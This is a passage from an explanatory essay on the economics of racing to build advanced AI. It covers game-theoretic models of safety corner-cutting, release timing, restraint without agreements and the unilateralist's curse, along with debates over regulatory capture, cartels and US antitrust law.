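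Extra teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and enmity is a half and μ is 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. But when μ is 2, the same change raises the risk from 19% to 44%.

The result about information depends heavily on the rule that the smallest lead wins everything. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and varied how much a small lead helps. Rivals who learn about each other may discover that they are close and cut safety drastically, or that they are far apart and compete less. On balance, the study found that public information was less risky than private information.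 According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), the exception is a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose their level of safety only once, so they can't use what they learn to reward a rival's caution or respond to its recklessness. Being able to do so is one of the main reasons real competitors might want to watch each other.

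### Releasing early, or waiting for someone else to

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied when developers release a model rather than how much they spend on safety. In their setup, each developer chooses between two release dates. It can release its model in the first period and withdraw it after that period if it turns out to be unsafe. Or it can spend the first period on beta testing, which finds some but perhaps not all dangers, and release the model in the second.

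The analysis starts with a single developer. A safe model earns it a profit of 1 and gives consumers a benefit of C, while an unsafe one does harm D, of which the developer pays L. The developer's incentives match society's only when L = D/(1 + C), which makes its share of the harm equal to its share of the benefit, as in the argument about Nordhaus's figures. If it earns $1 billion from a model that gives consumers another $4 billion, it gets a fifth of the benefit and should pay for a fifth of the harm.

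With two developers, each has a new motive to release first. They share the market equally if they release at the same time, but a developer that releases first and proves safe keeps a larger share in the second period. The reasons Choi and colleagues give include data from early users, which improves the model, and the trouble of switching models.

This invented case uses their formulas. A safe model earns $1 billion per period for whoever serves the market, an unsafe one costs $1 billion in liability, and each model has a 55% chance of being unsafe. The two models are so similar that they are either both safe or both unsafe, and beta testing always finds the danger. The table gives each developer's expected profit in millions of dollars.

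| Share an early developer keeps | If the rival waits | If the rival releases early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Wait 225, release 170 | Wait 180, release 175 | Both wait |
| 70% | Wait 225, release 215 | Wait 135, release 175 | Both wait or both release |
| 90% | Wait 225, release 305 | Wait 45, release 175 | Both release |

In this example, the developers learn nothing from an early release that they would not learn from a test, so together they always do best by waiting. At 90%, they release early anyway, and each makes $175 million instead of $225 million. At 70%, each does whatever it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues describe early release in this case as a race driven by the fear of missing out. Even if better liability law aligns the developers' joint incentives with society's, competition can still make both release too early.

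Similar models make this kind of race more likely. If two models are usually safe or unsafe together, a developer whose model is safe will probably face a rival in the second period, so a head start is worth more. Hayek's argument implies a benefit from many developers trying many methods, but AI developers also copy one another, which can have the opposite effect by making their models more similar.

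But the developers can also be too slow. Suppose that the chance of danger is 60%, that beta testing misses a quarter of dangers, and that an early developer keeps only 60% of the market. Both developers can then learn from an early release about dangers that testing may miss. Together they would make $200 million if one or both released immediately, but only about $138 million if both waited. However, a developer that releases first expects $40 million if the other waits, while the one that waits expects $160 million. If both wait, each expects about $69 million, so neither wants to go first.

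There is too little early release only when the benchmark is the developers' joint profit. Choi and colleagues show that if the two periods matter about equally and the harm to society is large enough, the public is better off when both developers wait. In that case, each developer's wish to let the other take the first risk protects the public.

In their analysis, developers can't spend money to make their models safer, which is a large gap that they acknowledge. Like Guerreiro and colleagues, they also assume that a developer can withdraw a dangerous model. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so this assumption doesn't fit their suggestion of public support for such models to reduce the advantage of being first.

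### More firms, more money and cheaper computing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between building AGI sooner and lowering the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

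They find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry as a whole spends more on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

An invented example shows why a firm might enter such a race. Suppose two firms are competing to build AGI, and any AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each firm loses 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 100. The winner expects 40 − 60 = −20, so a firm without rivals would not build AGI. But a firm that drops out while its rival carries on expects −60, because the catastrophe would hit it anyway. If it stays in and has an even chance of winning, it expects 20 − 60 = −40.

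Both firms would stop if each were sure the other would. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, the model helps explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while spending billions on AI, because common rules would relieve the pressure on all of them. A firm that could convincingly commit to going slower might also persuade its rivals to slow down.

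Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, where achieving AGI is worthwhile, firms use some of the extra resources to improve safety, and the risk of catastrophe falls. Above it, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms or adding a cautious public competitor can help in some circumstances.

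The model holds total resources fixed when comparing few firms with many. In practice, a new developer usually brings new investors, so its arrival increases both the number of firms and the money in the race. Nobody has measured the critical number of firms, so a government can't use the model to judge whether five frontier developers is too many.

Jensen and colleagues ask what happens when computing power becomes cheaper for everyone. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so one that is twice as good as its only rival wins two times in three. The odds that it avoids a disaster are

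s = A·X^α·p^(−θ),

where X is the computing power it spends on safety, p is its model's performance, and A is a constant. Performance in turn grows as computing power to the power β. The number θ measures how much harder a model is to make safe as it gets better.

Cheaper computing lets developers buy more of both. Doubling both amounts multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, those odds rise by 19% if θ is 0.5 but fall by 16% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues found that when the developers are identical, more expensive computing makes AI safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on computing power therefore improves safety if capable models are much harder to make safe, but reduces it if they are only slightly harder.

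They also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer could make the chance of a disaster as low as desired, because its rivals could no longer compete and it would have no need to hurry. But a small subsidy might only intensify the race, even if it went to a developer somewhat more concerned about safety than its rival. The result about large subsidies assumes that the size of the prize doesn't depend on how good the winning model is. A leader that could always earn more from a more capable model would still have a reason to keep increasing its model's capabilities after its rivals had given up.

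Jensen and colleagues worked out most of these results by computer for particular values, and they cite only limited evidence on how safety improves with computing power.

### Restraint without an agreement

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two developers that care only about profit could hold back without such an agreement.

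In the model, each developer can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily on its own. There is no danger as long as the more capable developer stays level with safety research or behind it. Once that developer gets ahead, each year brings some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both developers' profits.

The outcome depends on how large that risk is. Suppose a developer's profit grows by 40% a year if it races alone and by 20% a year if both race, while safety research advances half as fast as a racing developer. Also assume that both developers start level with safety research, and that the risk is the same every year the leader is ahead of safety research. The formulas then give these results.

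| Risk of disaster per year | Better for the two developers | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing | Race |
| 10% to 20% | Keeping pace with safety research | Either, depending on what each expects |
| Above 20% | Keeping pace with safety research | Hold back |

In the first row, racing isn't a failure when judged by joint profit, because both developers prefer it. It may still be a failure when judged against the social optimum, since the model leaves out harm to the public. In the last row, a developer gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so constant racing cannot last. The race to the bottom is a danger only in the middle row, where both developers would rather hold back but neither wants to do it alone.

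In the middle row, a threat can keep both developers from racing. Each holds back as long as the other does, and races forever if it sees the other speed up. They don't need a signed agreement, but each must be able to see what the other is doing.

AI developers use their best models internally before releasing them, which makes it difficult for rivals to see their progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's economic model, a developer that speeds up in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps most of the benefit even if the rival then races. If the developers discount future profits at 25% a year and the risk of disaster is 15% a year, restraint can survive if progress stays hidden for no more than about four years. If the risk is 11%, the limit is about eight months. They conclude that developers can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting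 an evaluator such as METR follow it. This makes METR's visit to Anthropic look more useful, although a rival could learn little from a report with most of the evidence redacted.

Two features of the model favour restraint. Its developers know how far safety research has progressed, which real developers don't, and in the example neither developer starts ahead of that research. If the leader is already far ahead of safety research, it loses too much by waiting for the research to catch up, so it keeps racing.

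*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes instead that a developer that stops can't start again. If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, competition advances the technology only to a limited extent. If each finds out only after a delay, a developer that stops first falls behind while its unaware rival keeps racing, so both may race until a disaster occurs.

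Whether developers stop racing also depends on trust. If two developers each think the other is too unlikely to ever stop, neither will. Faster news that a developer has stopped can help, because its rival will soon copy it. But it can also hurt, because each developer then loses less by racing until its rival has visibly stopped. If both wait for the other, neither stops first.

### Which assumptions matter most

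The models disagree about several policies because they differ in what they assume about the race.

| What varies | Makes too much risk more likely | Makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of being first | The leader keeps most of the market (Choi and colleagues) | Late developers can win customers back |
| What developers learn from a rival's release | Little, because their own tests are good (Choi and colleagues) | A lot, so each waits for the other |
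| What they know about each other | They are close, and choose only once (Armstrong and colleagues) | They can see a rival speed up and respond (Fudenberg and Koh) |
| Number of developers | More firms share the same resources (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Skill decides, and each knows only its own (Armstrong and colleagues) |
| Cheaper computing | Better models are much harder to make safe (Jensen and colleagues) | They are only slightly harder |

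Real developers make new decisions every week, as in the models of Fudenberg and Koh, so they can respond to what they learn about each other's progress. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no chance to do this, so that model doesn't show that developers should hide their progress from one another. But a report that two developers are nearly tied could still make both less careful if neither expects the other to hold back.

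The advantage of being first matters in nearly all of these models. The case for expecting a race to the bottom is weak if a developer that comes second loses only a few months' sales, even with many competitors and no law, but strong if it loses the whole market for good. In that second situation, making developers pay for the harm they cause may not be enough to prevent the race.

Whether the race counts as a failure can also depend on whose gains and losses are counted. In the two-lab example, each skipped test leaves the labs worse off by 10 in total. If it also brought people outside the labs a useful product sooner, and that was worth 12 to them, society would gain 2 overall, and an agreement to run the tests would help the labs but harm everyone else. If a catastrophe would hurt the public as well as the labs, the total harm from the race could easily be far greater than the labs'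 own losses.

A contest also does not make developers ignore danger altogether. In the models of Choi and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, rival developers hold back if they know the risk is high enough. In the table of yearly risks, two developers facing a risk of 25% would keep pace with safety research. But if both believed the risk was 5%, they would race, each thinking it was acting in its own interest.

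## The case that the problem is misjudged risk, not bad incentives

The people who run AI companies would die in an extinction-level catastrophe along with everyone else. Some people think this gives them all the incentive they need. On this view, company leaders who believed the risk was high would slow down without a law or an agreement. If they are going too fast, they must think the risk is low, or that their own company is the safest one to take it.

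On this view, externalities and ignorance call for different remedies. A tax can make a developer take account of harm to others, but a developer that misjudges harm it would want to avoid needs research into what AI will do. Most technologies have externalities, but the effects of decades of widespread AI use are unusually hard to predict.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs matter a lot. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compared debates about AI and found that those about extinction were mainly about what AI will do, not which outcomes are desirable. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the risks manageable. But people don't usually cite their own financial interest in a debate, and someone whose fortune depends on AI may sincerely come to believe that it is safe.

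### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who oppose slowing down often say that AI developers, or the United States and China, are in a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two labs that skip a safety test. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that this is true only if the risk is low. In its model, each of two sides can build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, or pause:

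1. If neither builds, nothing changes and each gets 0.
2. If only one builds, it keeps control of its AI with probability 1 − q. It then gains W and the other side loses W. With probability q it loses control, and each side suffers a loss of D.
3. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The possible gain and loss of W cancel out, so each side expects −qD.

If the rival pauses, building is worthwhile only when (1 − q)W is more than qD, so q must be below 1/(1 + D/W). That limit is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The table gives one side's expected result when W is 10 and D is 90.

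| Chance of losing control | Both pause | Only this side builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 |

At a 5% risk, each side does better by building, whether or not its rival builds, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each does better by building if its rival builds, but by pausing if its rival pauses. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each side does best when both pause, so neither would gain by breaking an agreement to pause.

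The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%", because a side that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival has won. In the model, the limit is 50% only if a catastrophe would be no worse than winning would be good. The limit doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because it applies to a side whose rival has paused.

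However, the worse losing is, the more each side must trust the other before it pauses. At a 20% risk, a side should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If losing were five times as bad (50 instead of 10), that threshold would rise to 71%. Ash's worry is therefore a serious obstacle to an agreement even in a stag hunt, and the post acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

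Other work on rivalry between states reaches similar conclusions. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that can each speed up by spending less on reducing risk. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once the countries think the downsides of speeding up outweigh the advantage of being first, although both may still speed up.

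### Why fear may not slow anyone down

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a huge catastrophe may not deter a developer whose rival will go ahead anyway. The developer suffers the catastrophe whether it comes first or second, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. Likewise, in the stag hunt, if the rival builds, building is better than pausing by 8 (−18 against −26), and that difference would be the same if D were a thousand times larger.

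Tan and the LessWrong post therefore disagree mainly about whether a rival might stop. Tan assumes the race is under way and the rival won't stop. He also assumes the rival would deploy its AI at the same time and with the same care. If one developer's restraint gave everyone another year for safety research, the risk would be lower and would no longer cancel out.

The post makes a different simplification by assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If the loser's AI is just as dangerous, two builders run a 36% risk instead of 20%. Each then expects −32.4 from building alongside its rival and −26 from pausing, so it should pause even if the rival doesn't. People may still race when it isn't in their interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares this kind of mistake to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without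 knowing whether treasure or soldiers are inside.

A developer may also race because it thinks it is safer than its rivals. Suppose each of two developers believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI and its rival has a 20% chance. If a catastrophe would do each of them 100 units of harm, each sees an extra benefit of 10 units in being first. If the harm would be 1,000 units, the extra benefit is 100. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and because of it the developers who fear a catastrophe most may hurry most. At least one of the two must be wrong about which is safer, but correcting their estimates of the harm wouldn't help.

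AI executives' public statements don't fit the idea that they all think the risk is low. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and Hassabis has called it "probably non-negligible". Fudenberg and Koh report that after Amodei proposed slowing down in September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support. Such statements don't commit them to anything, but they are what one would expect from people who would pause if they trusted their rivals to do the same.

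### Risks that fall only on the company that takes them

A contest can lead a company to take too much risk even if it judges the risk correctly and nobody else would be hurt. Suppose that if either lab in the earlier example skips its safety test, it has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it 100 and harm no one else.

A lab that skips the test still gains 20 from its better chance of winning and now expects to lose 10, so it skips the test regardless of what its rival does. If both skip, each expects 40 instead of 50. An auction in which even the losers pay their bids works similarly. Each bidder pays only its own bid, but together they waste a lot of money.

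So companies that would suffer from their own accidents won't always be careful enough. But a contest can push people only into risks that the prize makes worthwhile. In the example, if the accident would cost 300, the expected loss would be 30 and neither lab would skip the test.

For most people, no prize would make up for near-certain death. The argument from executives' own survival is therefore sound if they believe a catastrophe is likely, but much weaker if they think the risk is a few per cent.

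### What an executive stands to lose

People compare what they might lose with what they might gain, and they don't value their own lives as a share of the world's. An executive would therefore have reason to avoid a catastrophe that killed everyone, even though their own life would be only one of about eight billion lost, a far smaller share of the harm than the 5% in the earlier liability example.

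Suppose an executive would gain wealth and fame worth 5% of the value he places on the rest of his life, while an ordinary member of the public would gain benefits worth 0.5% of the value he places on his. If each thinks only of himself, the executive should accept a risk of death of up to about 5%, and the member of the public up to about 0.5%. Neither is mistaken about AI. But the executive has counted only the risk to himself, and a 5% risk to everyone means 400 million expected deaths.

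He might accept an even higher risk if he hoped that superintelligence would cure ageing, as one reader of the LessWrong post pointed out. An executive who also cared about his family and strangers would accept less risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms counted any of society's losses.

*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) adds that coordination problems further reduce the personal downside for an executive. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% with a company and 8% without it, closing the company reduces the executive's own risk by only 2 percentage points. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sees a little truth in the cynical explanation that people expect someone else to build superintelligence and want to get rich first. It also warns that simple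 game theory often misdescribes how people think.

### The unilateralist's curse

A mistake about risk is more dangerous when any one of several developers can act on it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group in which anyone can start a project will start too many harmful ones, even if every member wants only what is best for everyone. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so before him, but only one person had to think that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

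Suppose an AI project would make the world worse off, with a true value of −1. Each lab estimates its value and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single lab goes ahead if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 16%. If N labs make independent errors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^N, which is 40% for three labs and 58% for five.

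No lab in this example is selfish, reckless or biased. The average of the five estimates is more accurate than any single estimate, but the most optimistic lab decides what happens, and its estimate, the highest of the five, is usually much too high.

These figures hold only if the five labs' errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. The next table shows how the figures change if part of the variance in their errors is common to all five labs.

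| Part of the variance that is shared | Chance that at least one lab goes ahead | Chance if they act on their average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 1% |
| Half | 41% | 10% |
| Nine-tenths | 26% | 15% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

Shared beliefs weaken the curse, because five labs that think alike behave like one. But shared beliefs also make pooling estimates less useful, since pooling can't correct a mistake that all the labs make.

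A lab can allow for the curse without talking to anyone. If four labs could start a project and three haven't, the fourth has evidence that its own estimate of the project's value is too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when good and bad projects are equally common and true values vary about as much as the errors in the estimates, each of four labs should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1. With independent errors, this threshold would reduce the chance that at least one of them starts the harmful project from 50% to 9%.

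By the same arithmetic, a good agreement can fail. Suppose a pause would benefit the world but takes effect only if all five labs accept it. If each lab has an independent 84% chance of judging it correctly, the chance that all five do is only 42%. A majority vote would approve the pause 97% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm, since much progress came from people their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this the main objection to their argument. About one time in six, a single lab would pass up a project with a true value of plus 1, while at least one of five independent labs would almost always start it. But as with Hirshleifer's weakest-link goods, independence is not worth the risk when one lab's mistake could kill everyone.

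### What would help

The remedy depends on whether error or incentives are to blame. Suppose the true risk in the LessWrong model is 20%, but both sides believe it is 5%. Each will build no matter what the other does. Good evidence of the true risk would turn their prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and they could then agree to pause.

If the risk really is 5% and both know it, more evidence won't stop them from building. A charge of more than 9.5 on building would, because 9.5 is the most either side can gain by building instead of pausing. Sharing the prize would also weaken the motive to be first. But as *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* points out, an externality is harder to correct when people disagree about whether the harm is real, so a government may need better evidence before it can impose such a charge.

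Labs may be able to reduce both problems by pooling their judgement. If they compare their evidence, they can correct some of their errors and find out whether their rivals would be willing to pause. Bostrom and colleagues cite a precedent from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. At a conference the following February, they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. But AI developers have much more money at stake than the microbiologists did, and a lab that wants to go ahead has a reason to make its evidence look more reassuring than it is.

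## The case that coordination would do more harm than competition

Labs that want to pool their judgement or agree on a pause have to talk to one another, and Adam Smith distrusted such talks. In *Inequalities by the Policy of Europe*, a section of *The Wealth of Nations*, he wrote that people of the same trade seldom meet, even for fun, without the conversation ending in "a conspiracy against the public". He thought a ban on these meetings would be unworkable and inconsistent with liberty, but that the law "ought to do nothing to facilitate such assemblies", let alone make them necessary.

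Smith argued that conspiracies among traders are weak without the law's help. Where anyone may enter a trade, an agreement to restrict competition needs every trader's consent and lasts only until one of them changes his mind. A guild with legal powers can bind the minority and fine anyone who disobeys. Barely a year after the silk weavers of London were incorporated, they forbade any master to have more than two apprentices, and it took an act of Parliament to undo the rule. Guilds said they needed such powers to govern the trade well, but Smith replied that customers discipline a workman better than his guild does.

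A voluntary agreement among AI developers to be careful has the same weakness as an agreement to raise prices, since any developer can walk away from it. Legal force would make the agreement last, but could also help the developers overcharge customers or keep out newcomers.

### Real markets and real governments

In a 1962 paper, Kenneth Arrow argued that companies do too little research, because it is risky and because others can use the results without paying. He concluded that governments or other bodies that don't seek profit should fund more of it. In *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz replied that this doesn't follow, because Arrow had compared a real market with an ideal one instead of with what a real government would do. Demsetz called this the "nirvana" approach. The argument that markets supply too little AI safety research has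 the same form as Arrow's, so it also needs to compare real markets with what real governments would do.

In the earlier liability example, a developer that bears 5% of the harm from an accident leaves society with a total cost of $10.8 billion in safety spending and expected harm, compared with $2.8 billion at the social optimum. Even a regulator that made the developer spend $6 billion on safety, more than twice the right amount, would reduce the total to about $6 billion. But if the regulator required the right amount and also delayed a useful model so long that users lost $10 billion, the total would be $12.8 billion, which is worse than having no regulator.

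If the developer bears half the harm, the unregulated outcome is only about $0.15 billion worse than the optimum, so almost any mistake by a regulator would outweigh the gain. Demsetz's objection is therefore strong for harms that developers mostly pay for already, and much weaker for catastrophes. The objection also applies to people who oppose regulation. Reason's *Study* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, says even well-intentioned regulators do more harm than good. Applying that claim to AI would require comparing what regulators would probably do with what developers do without them.

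### A tie for first place

The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) would rather keep the competition. He favours an outcome in which all the leading companies, including Meta and Google, "roughly tie for first place" (*The correct model of AI CEO behavior*). He thinks their chief executives sincerely worry about safety, but worry even more that somebody else will win, because each believes the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. He also points out that the companies kept investing more in computing power while they talked about a pause.

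If Cowen is right about the executives, a tie is attractive because nobody has to decide which of them deserves to win, and a company that abused its position would have equally capable rivals. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams drop nearly all their precautions when the race is close. Cowen calls the situation standard competition at much higher stakes and says it makes him think of Adam Smith, though Smith wanted competing bankers to be banned from issuing small notes.

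### Do the companies fear AI or each other?

The writer Cory Doctorow is much more suspicious of the executives. *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026) argues that AI companies are trapped in ruinous competition because customers can change chatbots at almost no cost. After a major update to Anthropic's Claude, he says, many of OpenAI's best customers switched almost overnight. Makers of AI gadgets told him they could change supplier with a click. Each company must therefore go on paying for better models just to keep its customers.

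Doctorow thinks the companies could escape only by agreeing not to compete. That would break antitrust law and leave the market open to Chinese models that customers can run on their own computers. He suspects that fear of superintelligence gives the companies a way to get government help with both problems.

He is right that a slowdown could save the companies a lot of money, but that doesn't show that they invented the danger. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that people with nothing to gain from a cartel give the same warnings. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's top prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to warn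 about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander also shows that Amodei discussed the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired an adviser who proposed that AI labs form a coalition to prevent an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise money and win. So at least one executive apparently saw cooperation as a distraction from making money.

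This is strong evidence that the companies did not make up the danger to get a cartel, but much weaker evidence that a cartel would be good for the public. An executive who believes his own warnings can still prefer a safety rule that costs his rivals more than it costs him.

### Regulatory capture

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. George Stigler argued that small, organised groups can lobby for rules that benefit them, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. A few companies may each gain millions from a rule that costs each customer a few dollars, so only the companies hire lobbyists. The US airline industry is a well-known example. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) says that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major long-distance airlines (known as trunk carriers)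 in 40 years.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) applies the charge to Amodei's proposals for AI. It argues that Anthropic could afford independent testing and detailed compliance rules, but a start-up with ten employees could not. If compliance cost $2 million a year, for instance, that would be 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion and 40% for one that brings in $5 million. The article also predicts that limits on open models would push customers towards companies such as Anthropic.

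Others share the suspicion but draw different conclusions. Carney (2026) says in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big companies don't need to capture rules they created themselves. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The companies' sincerity doesn't remove the problem. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. The R Street Institute uses this theory to explain how safety campaigners might help large AI companies get rules that protect those companies from competition.

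But capture can also make rules too weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, who worried mainly about industry influence leading to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favour some goals over others. A LessWrong post, *reverse regulatory capture*, adds that an industry can complain of capture to avoid regulation. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to look closely at who wrote a rule and whom it binds, but we can't infer from it whether the rule will be too strict or too lax.

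Some of the burden on small companies is avoidable. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. That protects small start-ups, but a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if one of them released it.

The airlines' history also suggests keeping safety rules separate from rules about competition. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes. Congress abolished it in the 1980s but kept the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates safety, so airlines could compete freely on price but still had to meet common safety standards.

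### Too much power in a few hands

Agreements that limit who may build the most capable models could do harm beyond raising prices. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that an unregulated AI industry dominated by a few companies would harm politics and national security as well as the economy. Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026) summarises a related argument, that public bodies increasingly depend on AI companies, which can shape the law through their control of information and digital infrastructure. A regulator that needed a company's own models and engineers to understand its products would find it hard to resist that company.

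Rival labs provide some protection against the misuse of AI by any one of them. A safety researcher who loses a job at one lab can work for another, and a government that distrusts one supplier can use a second. If the labs merged or acted as one, the researcher and the government would both have fewer alternatives. Someone who mainly fears that a small group will misuse AI has good reason to want several strong developers, even if that means somewhat more accidents.

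Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to set rules on competition in advance, because they expect these to work better than lawsuits after the damage is done. A safety standard that applied equally to every developer could likewise reduce accidents without putting anybody in charge of all the models.

### A free-market economist who would allow collusion

In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, James Miller, an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, would consider allowing AI companies to collude in the way Smith warned about. If existing companies could limit competition, they would make higher profits and innovate less, which might slow the race to superintelligence. Miller thinks this could be a lesser evil, but he admits that the companies might become too powerful or even use their position to take over the world.

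His argument works like the cement example, in which a monopoly restricted output for its own reasons and happened to produce the right amount. But a cartel chooses its restrictions for profit, so they will reduce danger only by luck. This table gives invented figures, in billions of dollars, for agreements a group of developers might consider.

| Agreement | Developers' joint profit | Customers | Everyone else | Would developers agree? | Is society better off? |
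|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the results of safety tests | +1 | +2 | +4 | Yes | Yes (+7) |
| Pay for safeguards against fraud | −2 | 0 | +9 | No | Yes (+7) |
| Delay new models for a year, if AI is fairly safe | +6 | −15 | +4 | Yes | No (−5) |
| Delay new models for a year, if AI is very dangerous | +6 | −15 | +30 | Yes | Yes (+21) |

The developers reject the safeguards against fraud because the victims are neither customers nor shareholders. They accept the delay in both of the last two rows because it saves them $6 billion on computing either way, so the public can't judge how dangerous AI is from their willingness to slow down. Miller's case holds only if the last row describes the real world.

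A law can differ from a cartel. A legislature that counted everyone's gains and losses would require the safeguards against fraud, and would order the delay only if the danger were high enough. The law would also bind newcomers who had signed nothing, and developers wouldn't need to discuss prices. Permission to collude wouldn't stop a developer from leaving the cartel, and one reader of Miller's essay objected that each would have a strong incentive to leave. But real legislatures make mistakes too, and companies lobby them. The Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for critical harms, for example, might suit developers better than outsiders.

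### What American antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harm. But agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually illegal "per se", which means that courts won't consider the reasons for them.

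In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) applied these rules to ways AI developers might cooperate. Some of the pauses he considered come from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal that developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| What the developers do | How the law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Test one another's models or share reports of accidents | Lawful under the rule of reason |
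| Exchange planned prices or release dates along with safety data | Risky, because this could help them collude |
| Pause independently | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Sign separate contracts with one auditor, and all pause if any model fails | Uncertain |
| Agree with one another to pause | At serious risk of being illegal per se |
| Agree on a minimum price to pay for safety work | Illegal per se |
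| Pause because a law requires it | Lawful |

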